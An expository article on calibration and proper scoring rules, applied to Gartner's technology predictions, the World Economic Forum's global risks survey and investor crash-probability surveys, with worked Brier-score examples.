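# Turning analyst and industry forecasts into probabilities of catastrophe when the forecasts are not tested against outcomes

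## What does it mean for a forecast of catastrophe to be calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% probability occur. Meteorologists were testing rain forecasts this way by 1950. Research firms, insurers, survey organisers and panels of specialists also issue forecasts, including some of catastrophes, which are events whose harm far exceeds the ordinary losses in their field. People often quote these forecasts as if they were probabilities, although many contain none. For example, Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, predicts that a badly configured AI system will shut down vital infrastructure, such as a power grid, in a G20 country by 2028, but gives no probability.

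### Five kinds of forecast

Gartner's sentence is an analyst prediction, which is a statement by a research or advisory firm that something will happen by a given date. Read literally, "will" means a probability of 100%. Few readers believe that, and the firm probably does not intend it, so readers have to guess the intended probability.

A market or loss projection extends a trend, usually in money. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), a report from the research arm of a large reinsurer, projects insured losses from natural catastrophes of $148 billion in 2026 if the year follows the long-run trend of 5–7% real growth. The same trend implied $140 billion for 2025, when actual losses were $107 billion. That gap does not refute the projection, because the Institute also says that most years fall at or below the trend and a few very bad ones pull it up. So $148 billion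 is not the Institute's estimate for a typical year, and the projection gives an amount and a period but no probability.

The same report contains the output of a catastrophe model, a simulation that insurers use to estimate how often losses of each size will occur. Swiss Re Institute puts insured losses at $320 billion in a "peak year", which it defines as one where losses exceed the trend by at least one standard deviation (a common measure of how much yearly figures vary). Using its models, it estimates a 10% chance of a year of that size. This forecast is complete, with an event defined by a dollar threshold, a period of one year and a probability. But the Institute prints the 10% in a footnote, while the two dollar figures appear side by side in the summary and look like the same sort of number.

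In a perception survey, respondents rate or rank risks but don't give the probability of a defined event. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents scored the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7 over two years and over ten, and picked the one most likely to present a material global crisis in 2026. They also chose among five descriptions of the world's outlook, from "calm" (negligible risk of global catastrophes) to "stormy" (global catastrophic risks looming). The World Economic Forum reports that half expected a turbulent or stormy two years and 57% a turbulent or stormy decade. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe. If every respondent put the chance of a global catastrophe within two years at 3% and considered that high enough to choose "turbulent", which the questionnaire describes as "elevated risk", the survey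 would report that 100% expected a turbulent or stormy two years. The threshold for a global risk is also vague, because the World Economic Forum defines it by its effect on "a significant proportion" of world GDP, population or natural resources and gives no figure.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, paraphrases a question from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies: will a given state deploy a nuclear or biological weapon in the next ten or twenty-five years, according to the CIA Factbook? The question specifies the event, the period and the source for the answer, and the expert supplies the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy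 in earlier tournaments) estimated the risks of catastrophe and of human extinction from AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. The two groups disagreed most about AI, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Of the five, only the model and the elicitation produce numbers that a test of calibration can use as they stand.

### Fixing the event and its base rate

A test also needs resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast event happened. Muehlhauser collected old forecasts, some easier to check than others. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against measurements. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions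 or billions of users.

The base rate is the frequency of an event in its reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. This class is easy to choose for rain tomorrow but hard to choose for a national blackout caused by misconfigured AI. A forecaster could count all large blackouts in G20 countries, of which there are many, or only those with that particular cause, of which there may be none. Two careful forecasters who agree on all the facts can therefore start from very different base rates.

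### Calibrated and useless, informative and wrong

Suppose ten towns lie along a river and three of them flood during the year. A clerk who knows only the base rate, 3 in 10, gives every town a 30% chance of flooding. He is perfectly calibrated, since three of the ten towns flooded, but his forecasts don't show which towns were more likely to flood. Muehlhauser makes the same point with coin flips, where anyone can be calibrated by always forecasting a 50% chance of heads.

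A consultant studies the riverbanks and gives five towns a 90% chance of flooding and the other five a 50% chance. All three floods strike towns in the 90% group. Her probabilities are poorly calibrated, because only 60% of the "90%" towns flooded and none of the "50%" towns did. Her list is still far more useful to a mayor than the clerk's because it has discrimination, meaning that it gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

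Real forecasters make the consultant's mistake. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained half the time when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave less than 20%. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones but needed to adjust their probabilities.

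*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines forecasts as calibrated when, among all cases with the forecast value p, the event occurs in 100 · p percent. Because the definition applies to a set of cases, a single forecast of 17% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whatever happens. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies this to estimates of doom from AI, arguing that a superforecaster's 17% deserves attention, when it does, because she has said 17% about hundreds of other things and roughly 17% of them happened. Strictly speaking, "a calibrated forecast of catastrophe" can therefore only mean a forecast from a source that is calibrated over some larger set of cases, and it remains open whether those cases resemble catastrophes.

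### Two scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Write x for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (x − y)²

Logarithmic score = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x)

with natural logarithms here. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster's overall score is the mean over all her forecasts. (Brier's original version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.)

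Dimitriadis and colleagues write the mean Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and these parts match the river example. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, and for the ten towns it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Floods that followed | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 30% to all ten towns | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
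| Consultant | 90% to five, 50% to five | 3 of 5, 0 of 5 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Consultant, corrected | 60% to five, 0% to five | 3 of 5, 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The consultant's forecasts for the two groups missed the true frequencies by 0.3 and 0.5. The mean of the squares of these gaps is 0.17, which is enough to put her behind the clerk. Relabeling her 90% forecasts as 60% and her 50% forecasts as 0% would keep all her information and score better than either of them. This correction is easy only because the outcomes are known. Before the year ends, nobody knows how often the events she rates at 90% will happen.

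For a forecast of 5%, the Brier score is 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not. The logarithmic scores in the same two cases are 3.00 and 0.051. The next table compares these with the scores for other forecasts, and adds the score a forecaster should expect if she really believes the probability is 5%.

| Stated probability | Brier: happens | Brier: does not | Brier: expected | Log: happens | Log: does not | Log: expected |
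|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.0500 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 3.00 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.0700 | 1.61 | 0.223 | 0.292 |

The smallest number in both "expected" columns is in the row for 5%. This illustrates a strictly proper score, one for which a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by stating her real belief. If she believes the probability is p and states x, her expected Brier score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Her choice of x does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when x equals p.

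Other penalties that look just as sensible can reward dishonest forecasts. If the penalty is the distance between x and y, a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% expects a penalty of 0.095 when she says 5% and 0.05 when she says 0%. She does better by denying a danger that she believes in. Brier complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", and he designed his score to leave them no reason to.

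*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two scores treat very small probabilities differently, which matters for catastrophe. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of infinity, and their average logarithmic score stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. This happened to the Korean Space Weather Agency in a contest on solar flares, where its forecasts got a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's but an infinite logarithmic score. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin".

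He has a point about everyday events. For catastrophes, the Brier score has the opposite fault: it hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.01%, a difference that matters a great deal to an insurer setting aside capital. If the event happens, the two forecasts get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, and logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2.

### What counts as a track record

A track record is a complete set of a source's past forecasts, scored against outcomes. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly. We can't work out a success rate from either list, because we don't know how many forecasts the writer left out.

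The criteria for judging a forecast and the source of data must be set before the outcome is known. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check otherwise. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. The forecaster must also have given a probability. If half of a firm's predictions come true, the firm is very well calibrated if it gave each one 50%, but poorly calibrated if it gave each one 90%.

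Finally, the score needs a baseline for comparison. In its guide to checking forecasts, the WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a group of meteorologists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to earn a good Brier score without skill. If an event strikes one year in a hundred, a forecaster who gives it zero probability every year ends the century with a mean score of 0.01, far better than the corrected consultant's 0.12, despite contributing nothing. The remedy is to score a simple rule on the same questions and check whether the forecaster beat it. Meteorologists use the long-run average or "same as today", and Tetlock used a "dart-throwing chimp" that spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.

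Ordinary business forecasts could meet all these conditions, because their deadlines are a few years off and many of their outcomes are public. But usually nobody goes back to check them. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the best-known long-range forecasting studies were never checked by the people who ran or paid for them.

It is hard to check whether forecasts of global catastrophe are calibrated. Seismologists can score forecasts of rare earthquakes by dividing a region into a grid and averaging the scores over its cells, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) describes, but a global catastrophe can't be divided this way. Some forecasts also take too long to resolve. A few of Tetlock's questions ran for a hundred years and, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), can be settled in 2097. Suppose that one expert gives human extinction by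 2100 a 5% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores will differ by only 0.0024, and if it does not, nobody will be able to calculate them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities for AI.

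## How often have technology analysts' predictions come true?

There is little public evidence about how accurate analysts' predictions are, although they should be among the easiest forecasts to score. Most fall due within five years, and many concern sales, budgets or other things that leave records. Gartner once gave itself a hit rate of 71%, and a smaller rival, Nucleus Research, gave itself 94%, but both figures are quoted without the list of predictions they are based on. Both also cover ordinary business technology far more than disasters.

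### How Gartner makes a prediction

Gartner calls its predictions "strategic planning assumptions", which clients can build into their plans. *Predicts 2009* (Schlegel, Beyer and colleagues, 2008), a note on business intelligence software, which companies use to analyse their own data, shows the usual form. One entry opens with the assumption that business units such as sales or finance will control at least 40% of spending on this software by 2012. It then lists the responsible analysts, their key findings, the implications for the market and some advice. The main finding is that business users told Gartner they had lost confidence in their IT departments. That is a reason to expect some of the budget to move, but the analysts don't explain how they arrived at 40% or 2012.

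According to Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs*, a set of answers about the firm's independence, analysts from around the world then peer-review all content, and managers must review it before publication. The reviewers look for inconsistencies in the methods, data and conclusions, which may well catch a bad argument. But the FAQs describe no later step of comparing predictions with what happened.

Gartner (2026) says in a standing notice that its publications are opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact". In material on its predictions for 2019, it advised clients to treat predictions with long horizons as less likely to come true than those with short ones, and to watch for "near-term flags" that show whether a prediction is on course. Clients can use this advice to rank predictions roughly by likelihood, but not to tell whether a two-year prediction has a 90% or a 60% chance of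 coming true.

### The probabilities that Gartner used to print

Gartner used to give its clients forecasts with probabilities attached. At a symposium in October 2001, Claunch (2001), in *Industry Trends and Directions Scenario*, gave a probability of 0.8 to the assumption that e-business would stop being a separate set of activities between 2006 and 2008. Gartner (2005) gave 0.7 to the assumption that at least 75% of IT organisations would change their role by 2011. In October 2005, Gartner vice president Mark Driver gave an 80% chance that 75% of mainstream IT organisations would have formal open-source strategies by 2010, according to *Gartner Predicts, Errs on Open Source* (Webster, 2005). Gartner was still publishing such probabilities in March 2006, when its *DBMS Spending and Deployment Trends* (2006) gave 0.7 to the database MySQL becoming a serious choice for critical applications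 by 2008.

The December 2008 note by Schlegel and colleagues has no probabilities, so Gartner seems to have dropped them between these two dates, though its research teams may not all have done so at once. Gartner does not appear to have explained why.

Readers could have used the probabilities to test Gartner's calibration. The percentages that remain describe the predicted outcome rather than its probability. For example, in December 2021 Gartner (2021) predicted that by 2025, 30% of critical infrastructure organisations would suffer a security breach that halted a critical system. Gartner's older format would have added the probability that the share would be that high.

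### What the audits counted

Analyst firms and journalists occasionally check past predictions against outcomes. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?*, an Australian cover story from the late 1990s, reports an internal Gartner study and adds the magazine's own review. Tech Monitor, a business technology magazine, interviewed an analyst at Forrester, one of Gartner's main competitors, about Forrester's yearly reviews. Ian Campbell of Nucleus Research scored his own firm's predictions in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* (Campbell, 2015).

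| Review | Predictions covered | Grader | Result | What the account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 1997 | 400 assumptions made in 1992 | Gartner | 71% accurate | The list and the grading rules |
| Gartner, 2008 | Two predictions made in 2005 | Gartner | One right, one wrong | The other predictions from 2005 |
| Computerworld | A selection from the early to mid-1990s, mostly by Gartner and its competitor IDC | A reporter | No overall rate | The full list and any rules fixed in advance |
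| Forrester, yearly | The previous year's predictions | Forrester | None quoted | The results and the grading rules |
| Nucleus Research, 2015 | 120 predictions over 12 years | Nucleus Research | 94.2% accurate | The list and the grading rules |

Gartner's 71% is hard to interpret without probabilities. A client who took "will" literally and gave each of the 400 assumptions a probability of 100% would have had a mean Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time. If she had given each one 70%, which is typical of the probabilities Gartner printed a decade later, she would have scored 0.21 and been almost perfectly calibrated.

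The hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. Computerworld points out that analysts can be right 100% of the time if they state the obvious in general enough terms. Gartner took its 71% as a sign that it had struck the right balance between obvious and difficult predictions, but there was no baseline to test this against, such as the hit rate of a client who assumed that current trends would continue. Nucleus Research's 94.2% (113 of 120) could reflect better analysts or safer predictions. Campbell complains that he has "yet to see a track record" from Gartner, IDC or Forrester, but his own figure does not amount to a track record either, because he does not list the 120 predictions or say how he graded them.

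Gartner did best on platforms and operating systems (73%) and worst on enterprise applications and their development (68%). This difference may be due to chance. If each area had 100 assumptions, two areas in which the analysts were equally good would still differ by about five points on average.

Firms can also be too generous when they grade their own predictions. In 2005 Gartner predicted that by 2006 more than 30% of large companies and government agencies with strategic business intelligence projects would have set up a special team to coordinate them. Schlegel and colleagues judged this "accurate" because 31% of respondents had such a team when Gartner surveyed people at its own business intelligence conferences. But Gartner ran these surveys in 2008, and the analysts say the trend had kept growing since the 2006 deadline. If 31% had a team in 2008, the share in 2006 was probably below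 30%, which would make the prediction wrong. The surveys probably also overstated the share, because people who attend a business intelligence conference are more likely than most to work somewhere that takes the subject seriously.

Outside graders can be just as lenient. The website *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?* scores the technology trends that Gartner has named each year since 2014. For the 2019 trend *Digital Ethics and Privacy*, it gives five out of five to the prediction that privacy, trust and ethics would become "critical concerns". Its evidence includes the enforcement of the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, and the passage of California's privacy act a month later. Both laws were in the news before 2019 began.

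Critics who want to embarrass the analysts pick out failed predictions. Tech Monitor reports that Forrester predicted flat advertising spending for 2018, when it grew by 6.3% in the UK and 4.1% in the US, and that IDC predicted in 2011 that Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS by 2016. By the end of 2016 Windows Phone had less than 1% of the market. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from examples chosen because they failed. The date of the IDC forecast is also disputed, since Campbell says that IDC's 2011 prediction was for 2015 and that IDC moved it to 2016 a year later.

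For catastrophes, Computerworld's review is the most useful of these because it also looked for events that the analysts had not predicted. A hit rate measures only the predictions that analysts made. Gartner graded the assumptions that its analysts had written down in 1992, so a disaster that none of them foresaw would have lowered the score only if it made another prediction wrong.

Computerworld's reporter found that the analysts had done very well on established subjects such as mainframes and data storage, and less well on new ones. They struggled with what the article calls "Big Hit" events, which have huge effects and are hard to time. They missed the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, as nearly everyone did, and many of them missed the rise of the World Wide Web. In 1996 IDC expected the world semiconductor market to reach $300 billion in two years, but it came to about $125 billion.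 IDC also expected IT spending in the Asia-Pacific region to grow by 16% in 1997–98, but it fell by 26%.

The reporter's method was also loose. The reporter chose which predictions to examine, and relied on a former president of an Australian user group for an opinion on the programming language Java. Many predictions were worded too cautiously to count as clear successes or failures. For example, analysts would say that the market share of token ring, a networking technology on its way out, would "continue to drop", but would not call it a dead end.

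### Cyber attacks that harm or kill

Wording matters even more when the prediction is about a disaster. In July 2021, Gartner (2021) predicted that by 2025 attackers would have weaponised operational technology "to successfully harm or kill humans". Gartner defines operational technology as hardware and software that monitors or controls equipment, assets and processes, such as the control system of a chemical plant. It also predicted that the financial impact of fatal attacks on cyber-physical systems, a broader category that includes robots and drones, would exceed $50 billion by 2023.

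The best-known event that might count as a prediction coming true is the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals in London. Criminals locked its IT systems and demanded a ransom, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

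| Question | The prediction came true if... | It did not if... |
|---|---|---|
| Was this operational technology? | systems that run a blood laboratory control a physical process | the attackers only locked ordinary IT systems |
| Must the attackers intend harm? | a death is enough, whatever they wanted | they must want to hurt people, and these wanted money |
| Must the attack be the main cause? | one contributing factor is enough | the patient would have to have survived without it |

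The deadline is the only unambiguous part of the wording, since June 2024 falls before 2025 on any reading. But a grader who checked in January 2025 would have recorded a miss, because the hospital had not yet announced the death.

Gartner's text supports the strict reading. It describes attackers moving from disrupting plants to compromising them "with intent to create physical harm". It lists three main motives (actual harm, reduced output and damage to a manufacturer's reputation), and ransom is not among them. On that reading, Synnovis does not count and the prediction probably failed, because no well-known case from those years involves attackers deliberately injuring someone through an industrial control system.

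By December, though, Gartner had changed the target to "a critical infrastructure cyber-physical system", and in the same press release it gave healthcare as an example of critical infrastructure. Synnovis fits this version better. A client who saved the July press release could therefore judge the prediction differently from one who saved the December release, though both would remember it as the same prediction.

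On the lenient reading, Gartner's prediction was much less bold than it sounded, because something very like the predicted event had arguably happened ten months before the prediction. In September 2020 a patient in Germany died after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors later concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death, but the lenient reading would count loose connections of this kind. A single injury would also have been enough to fulfil the prediction, although readers probably imagined something like an exploding refinery.

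No such argument supports Gartner's prediction of $50 billion in costs. The White House put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack, often called the costliest in history, at about $10 billion, and NotPetya is not known to have killed anyone. For Gartner to be right, fatal attacks would have had to cost five times as much by 2023. Gartner's total includes lost reputation, which is hard to measure, but nothing on the public record comes close to $50 billion, and the Synnovis attack came too late to count. The two predictions also fit together badly, because fatal attacks could cost $50 billion by 2023 only if some had happened by then, which implies an earlier deadline for the deaths than the one in the headline.

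### Two predictions about AI that are still open

Gartner (2025) predicted in October 2025 that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because of insufficient safeguards. Gartner does not say who is counting, in which countries, or what a claim is, so the prediction is hard to check, even though the number makes it look easier to check than the 2021 predictions. "Claims" might mean only lawsuits, or also claims that companies and insurers settle out of court. It is also unclear whether a fatal crash in a car with driver-assistance software would count.

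These choices could change the total greatly. When Gartner made the prediction, the press had reported only a handful of lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, including Megan Garcia's against Character.AI in 2024 and the Raine family's against OpenAI in August 2025. If only such cases count, their number would have to grow several hundredfold in fourteen months for the prediction to come true, which looks very unlikely with less than three months left. A broader count that included cars, medical software and out-of-court claims would start from a higher figure, and a single mass action with many plaintiffs could add hundreds. Gartner gave no starting figure, so the required increase is unknown.

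The prediction of an AI-caused shutdown in a G20 country by 2028 came from the same part of Gartner as the 2021 warning, and the same analyst, Wam Voster, spoke for both. No shutdown that clearly fits the description appears to have happened by early October 2026, but at least fifteen months remain. Gartner supports the prediction with a hypothetical case in which a badly configured model on a power network misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. It cites no past incident of this kind, even a small one.

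The prediction also sets no minimum size or length for a shutdown, so any probability depends on which shutdowns count. The cause could also be hard to establish. Voster's examples of what might go wrong are "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", and only investigators with access to an operator's systems could find a mistake like that. In April 2025 a blackout cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and the Spanish government took about seven weeks to publish its findings, which blamed poor voltage control. Spain would not have counted whatever the cause, because it is a permanent guest at G20 summits, not a member.

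### Who gains from an alarming prediction

A research firm can gain from a prediction long before anyone can check it. Journalists use predictions for stories and suppliers use them to justify their product strategies, as Tech Monitor notes. The issues Gartner examined for its top 2011 predictions included "relevance, impact and audience appeal", according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Gartner Reveals Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users for 2011* (2010). An IBM publication carried the full research note, *Gartner's Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users, 2011 and Beyond* by Gammage, Plummer and colleagues (2010). IBM also hosts a copy of Gartner's 2006 note on databases, which predicted strong growth in a market where IBM sells.

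Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs* says that influence over its content "is not, and has never been, for sale", and that analysts may not own shares in the companies they cover. The page also says that technology vendors buy Gartner's services and exhibition space at its conferences, and that companies can buy the right to distribute its research. These payments don't show that any prediction is biased. But even without influencing analysts, vendors can wait for predictions that suit them and pay to reprint those, so the public sees more of the predictions that help companies sell their products.

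Gartner's quotation rules have a similar effect. With some exceptions, outsiders may quote only research that is less than twelve months old. The rule sensibly keeps outdated advice out of advertisements, but it also means that people have usually stopped quoting a five-year prediction by the time the five years are up.

Disaster predictions usually come with something to do or buy. The 2021 warning about deaths introduced a list of ten security controls, a longer report for paying clients and the dates of three conferences. Gartner (2025) listed the "death by AI" prediction among the highlights of a conference, with the advice to "create contingency funds for damaging AI incidents". Much of this advice, such as keeping a factory's control systems separate from its office network, is sound whether or not the predictions come true. Clients can therefore be satisfied with the advice and never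 ask about the prediction.

Clients could in principle punish a firm for bad predictions by cancelling their subscriptions, but the IT executives who spoke to Tech Monitor hardly seemed to use the predictions. Greg Morley, who runs IT at the British property company United Living, called them "an interesting read" and gave more weight to his peers. He said he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of what the analysts had got right and wrong. DevX, a site for software developers, has complained that analyst firms rarely check their own past predictions, even though they tell clients to measure the accuracy of their predictive models.

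### When a warning prevents the disaster

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, analysts can reasonably argue that their warning may have prevented it. For example, if infrastructure operators read Gartner's warning of a shutdown and install the manual override that Gartner recommends, the shutdown may never happen.

Analysts can defend any failed warning, even a useless one, by saying that people acted on it. Suppose the chance of a shutdown by 2028 is 20% if operators ignore the warning and 5% if they act on it. There will probably be no shutdown in either case (the chances are 80% and 95%), so a few years without one are very weak evidence that the warning worked. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that operators would act on the warning should raise that to only 54% if no shutdown occurs by 2028.

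Better evidence would come from operators, who could report whether they installed overrides after the warning and whether any of those overrides stopped a failing system. For the 2021 prediction, the little evidence Gartner published does not support the defence. In a survey of 401 people in industry, 38% expected to increase spending on security for operational technology by 5–10% that year, and another 8% expected a larger increase. But Gartner ran the survey in April and May, before it published the warning in July, so the warning can't have prompted those plans. Gartner also thought that the extra money might not make up for years of underinvestment.

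The defence is weaker still for the G20 prediction, because a shutdown in any one member country would fulfil it. Even if operators in Germany and Japan followed all of Gartner's advice, a careless operator elsewhere could still prove the firm right. If Gartner believes that overrides would prevent the disaster, it could give separate probabilities for a shutdown with and without them, and record how many operators had installed them by the deadline.

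## What do surveys of executives and investors say about catastrophe?

Surveys of executives and investors are another common source of figures about disaster. The best known, the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of global risks, contains no probabilities, so nobody can test its calibration. Two long-running American surveys do collect numerical estimates, one about stock-market crashes and the other about the range of likely market returns. Respondents to both are badly calibrated, but the two groups err in opposite directions.

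### How the global risks survey works

The World Economic Forum recruits respondents from its own network of academics, executives, officials and people in civil society. It received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and questionnaires completed in under two minutes. Of those respondents, only 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk and 928 answered the question about the world's outlook, so the widely quoted figures about a "turbulent or stormy" world come from 71% of the sample.

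Severity here means the likely impact on the world's population, economy or environmental resources. The organisers average each risk's scores, which run from 1 to 7, and rank the 33 risks by the result. Respondents don't say how likely each risk is, so one person may give a 7 to a risk because it would be terrible and another because she expects it to happen. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that harm from AI ranks 30th over two years and 5th over ten. Respondents may think that AI will become more dangerous, or only that ten years leave more time for something to go wrong.

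Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Biodiversity loss fell five places in the two-year ranking between the 2025 and 2026 reports, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). It could have fallen that far without anyone becoming less worried about it, if the scores of five other risks rose above its own.

### Why a share of respondents is not a probability

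The outlook question comes closest to a forecast of catastrophe, because its five answers, from "calm" to "stormy", describe levels of risk. The middle answer, "unsettled", means a moderate risk of global catastrophes. For the next ten years, 57% chose the two highest-risk answers, "turbulent" or "stormy". This reveals little about the chance of a catastrophe, as an example with two imaginary groups of 100 people shows.

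| | Chance given by the 57 who choose turbulent or stormy | Chance given by the other 43 | Share choosing turbulent or stormy | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 1% | 57% | 2.7% |
| Group B | 60% | 20% | 57% | 42.8% |

People in group A reasonably consider a 4% chance of global catastrophe alarming, while people in group B routinely expect trouble and use strong words only for outcomes that are more likely than not. If group A put the chance at 4% and group B put it above 50%, a survey that asked only how alarmed they were would publish the same result for both.

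A question with a numerical threshold would narrow the possibilities. Suppose respondents had to say whether the chance exceeds a threshold t, and a share s said yes. Their mean probability must then lie between s × t and s + (1 − s) × t. With a threshold of 50% and a share of 57%, it lies between 28.5% and 78.5%. That range is wide, but it would rule out group A. The words "elevated" and "looming" set no threshold, so the actual share rules out none of the possibilities.

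Changes in the share are just as hard to interpret. Business Today (2026) reports that the share expecting a turbulent or stormy two years rose by 14 percentage points in a year. If many respondents were close to the border between "unsettled" and "turbulent", a small shift in their private estimates, such as from 9% to 11%, could explain the whole rise.

The respondents were probably describing the general mood they expected in each period, and may not have been thinking of probabilities at all. Any catastrophe in the next two years is also a catastrophe in the next ten, so the ten-year chance can't be smaller and should usually be much larger. Yet according to Arab News, 90% chose "unsettled" or worse for the next two years and 89% did so for the next ten.

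### Did earlier editions foresee the pandemic?

Before 2020, respondents rated the likelihood of each risk as well as its impact, but on a scale, not as a percentage. Pandemics ranked fourth by impact in the 2007 edition. Infectious diseases ranked second by impact in the January 2015 edition, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In the January 2020 edition, based on a survey from the previous autumn, they had dropped to tenth by impact and were outside the top ten by likelihood. They ranked first by impact in the next year's edition.

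An admirer could pick editions to argue that the reports had warned of a pandemic for 13 years, and a critic could pick others to argue that respondents had become less attentive to the danger just before it arrived. Zurich, an insurance company that sponsors the report, was similarly selective in *What the Global Risks Report got right?* (2024), a video released before the 2024 edition. The video credits the report with "a long track record" of flagging threats that came to pass, and looks back at three "prescient warnings". The report had appeared every year since 2006, usually with two or three dozen risks, so Zurich had several hundred ratings to choose from.

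A systematic evaluation would have to include every risk in every edition, with rules fixed in advance for deciding whether each one happened. It could then check whether the risks that respondents rated as more likely happened more often, which would test discrimination but not calibration. Some risks would be impossible to score. According to the World Economic Forum, societal polarisation has been in the top ten for both the two-year and ten-year horizons in each of the last five editions, but it has no obvious date on which it happens or fails to happen.

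The recent rankings have kept following the news. In the 2023 edition, after prices had surged in 2022, respondents ranked the cost-of-living crisis as the top risk over the next two years. In the 2026 edition, after a year of tariff disputes, they ranked geoeconomic confrontation first, a category that covers tariffs and sanctions. Such rankings may describe current worries well, but they are a poor guide to disasters that have not been in the news.

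### Investors and the next crash

The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and institutional investors since 1989. One question asks for the probability that, within six months, the United States will have a "catastrophic stock market crash" like those of 28 October 1929 and 19 October 1987. The US market fell by 12.8% on the first day and 22.6% on the second, so the question has a fairly clear threshold for catastrophe.

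Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024), in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, analysed 16,214 responses and found that the mean estimated probability of a crash within six months was 19.3%. They estimate the historical rate at 1.7%, or two crashes in the 118 half-years from late October 1929 to the end of 1988. Because that period begins just days before the first crash, it makes the respondents' answers look closer to the historical rate than a longer period would. Over the whole history of the Dow Jones index, the rate is about 1%.

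*Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim, 2016) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 19% for 1989 to 2015. At least half of the respondents therefore gave a chance about six times the historical one or higher, so a few very frightened investors do not explain the gap.

As a rough check, if 19% had been right, about 12 of the 64 half-years from 1989 to 2020 should have contained a crash. Only one did, and it barely met the threshold. On 16 March 2020 the Dow fell by 12.9%, slightly more than in October 1929, but the broader S&P 500 fell by 12.0%, which would not have counted. An investor who answered 19% in every half-year would have had a mean Brier score of 0.046 on the Dow's figures, three times as bad as the 0.015 for one who always answered 1.7%.

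Some respondents may have been thinking of a slower slump, like the one in 2008, so Goetzmann and colleagues also compared the answers with the prices of options, which investors can use to insure against a fall in the market. These prices implied an average chance of 6.2% that the S&P 500 would fall by at least 15% over six months, which is close to how often large American stocks have done so since 1926. The survey answers were three times as high, even though this definition of a crash is easier to meet.

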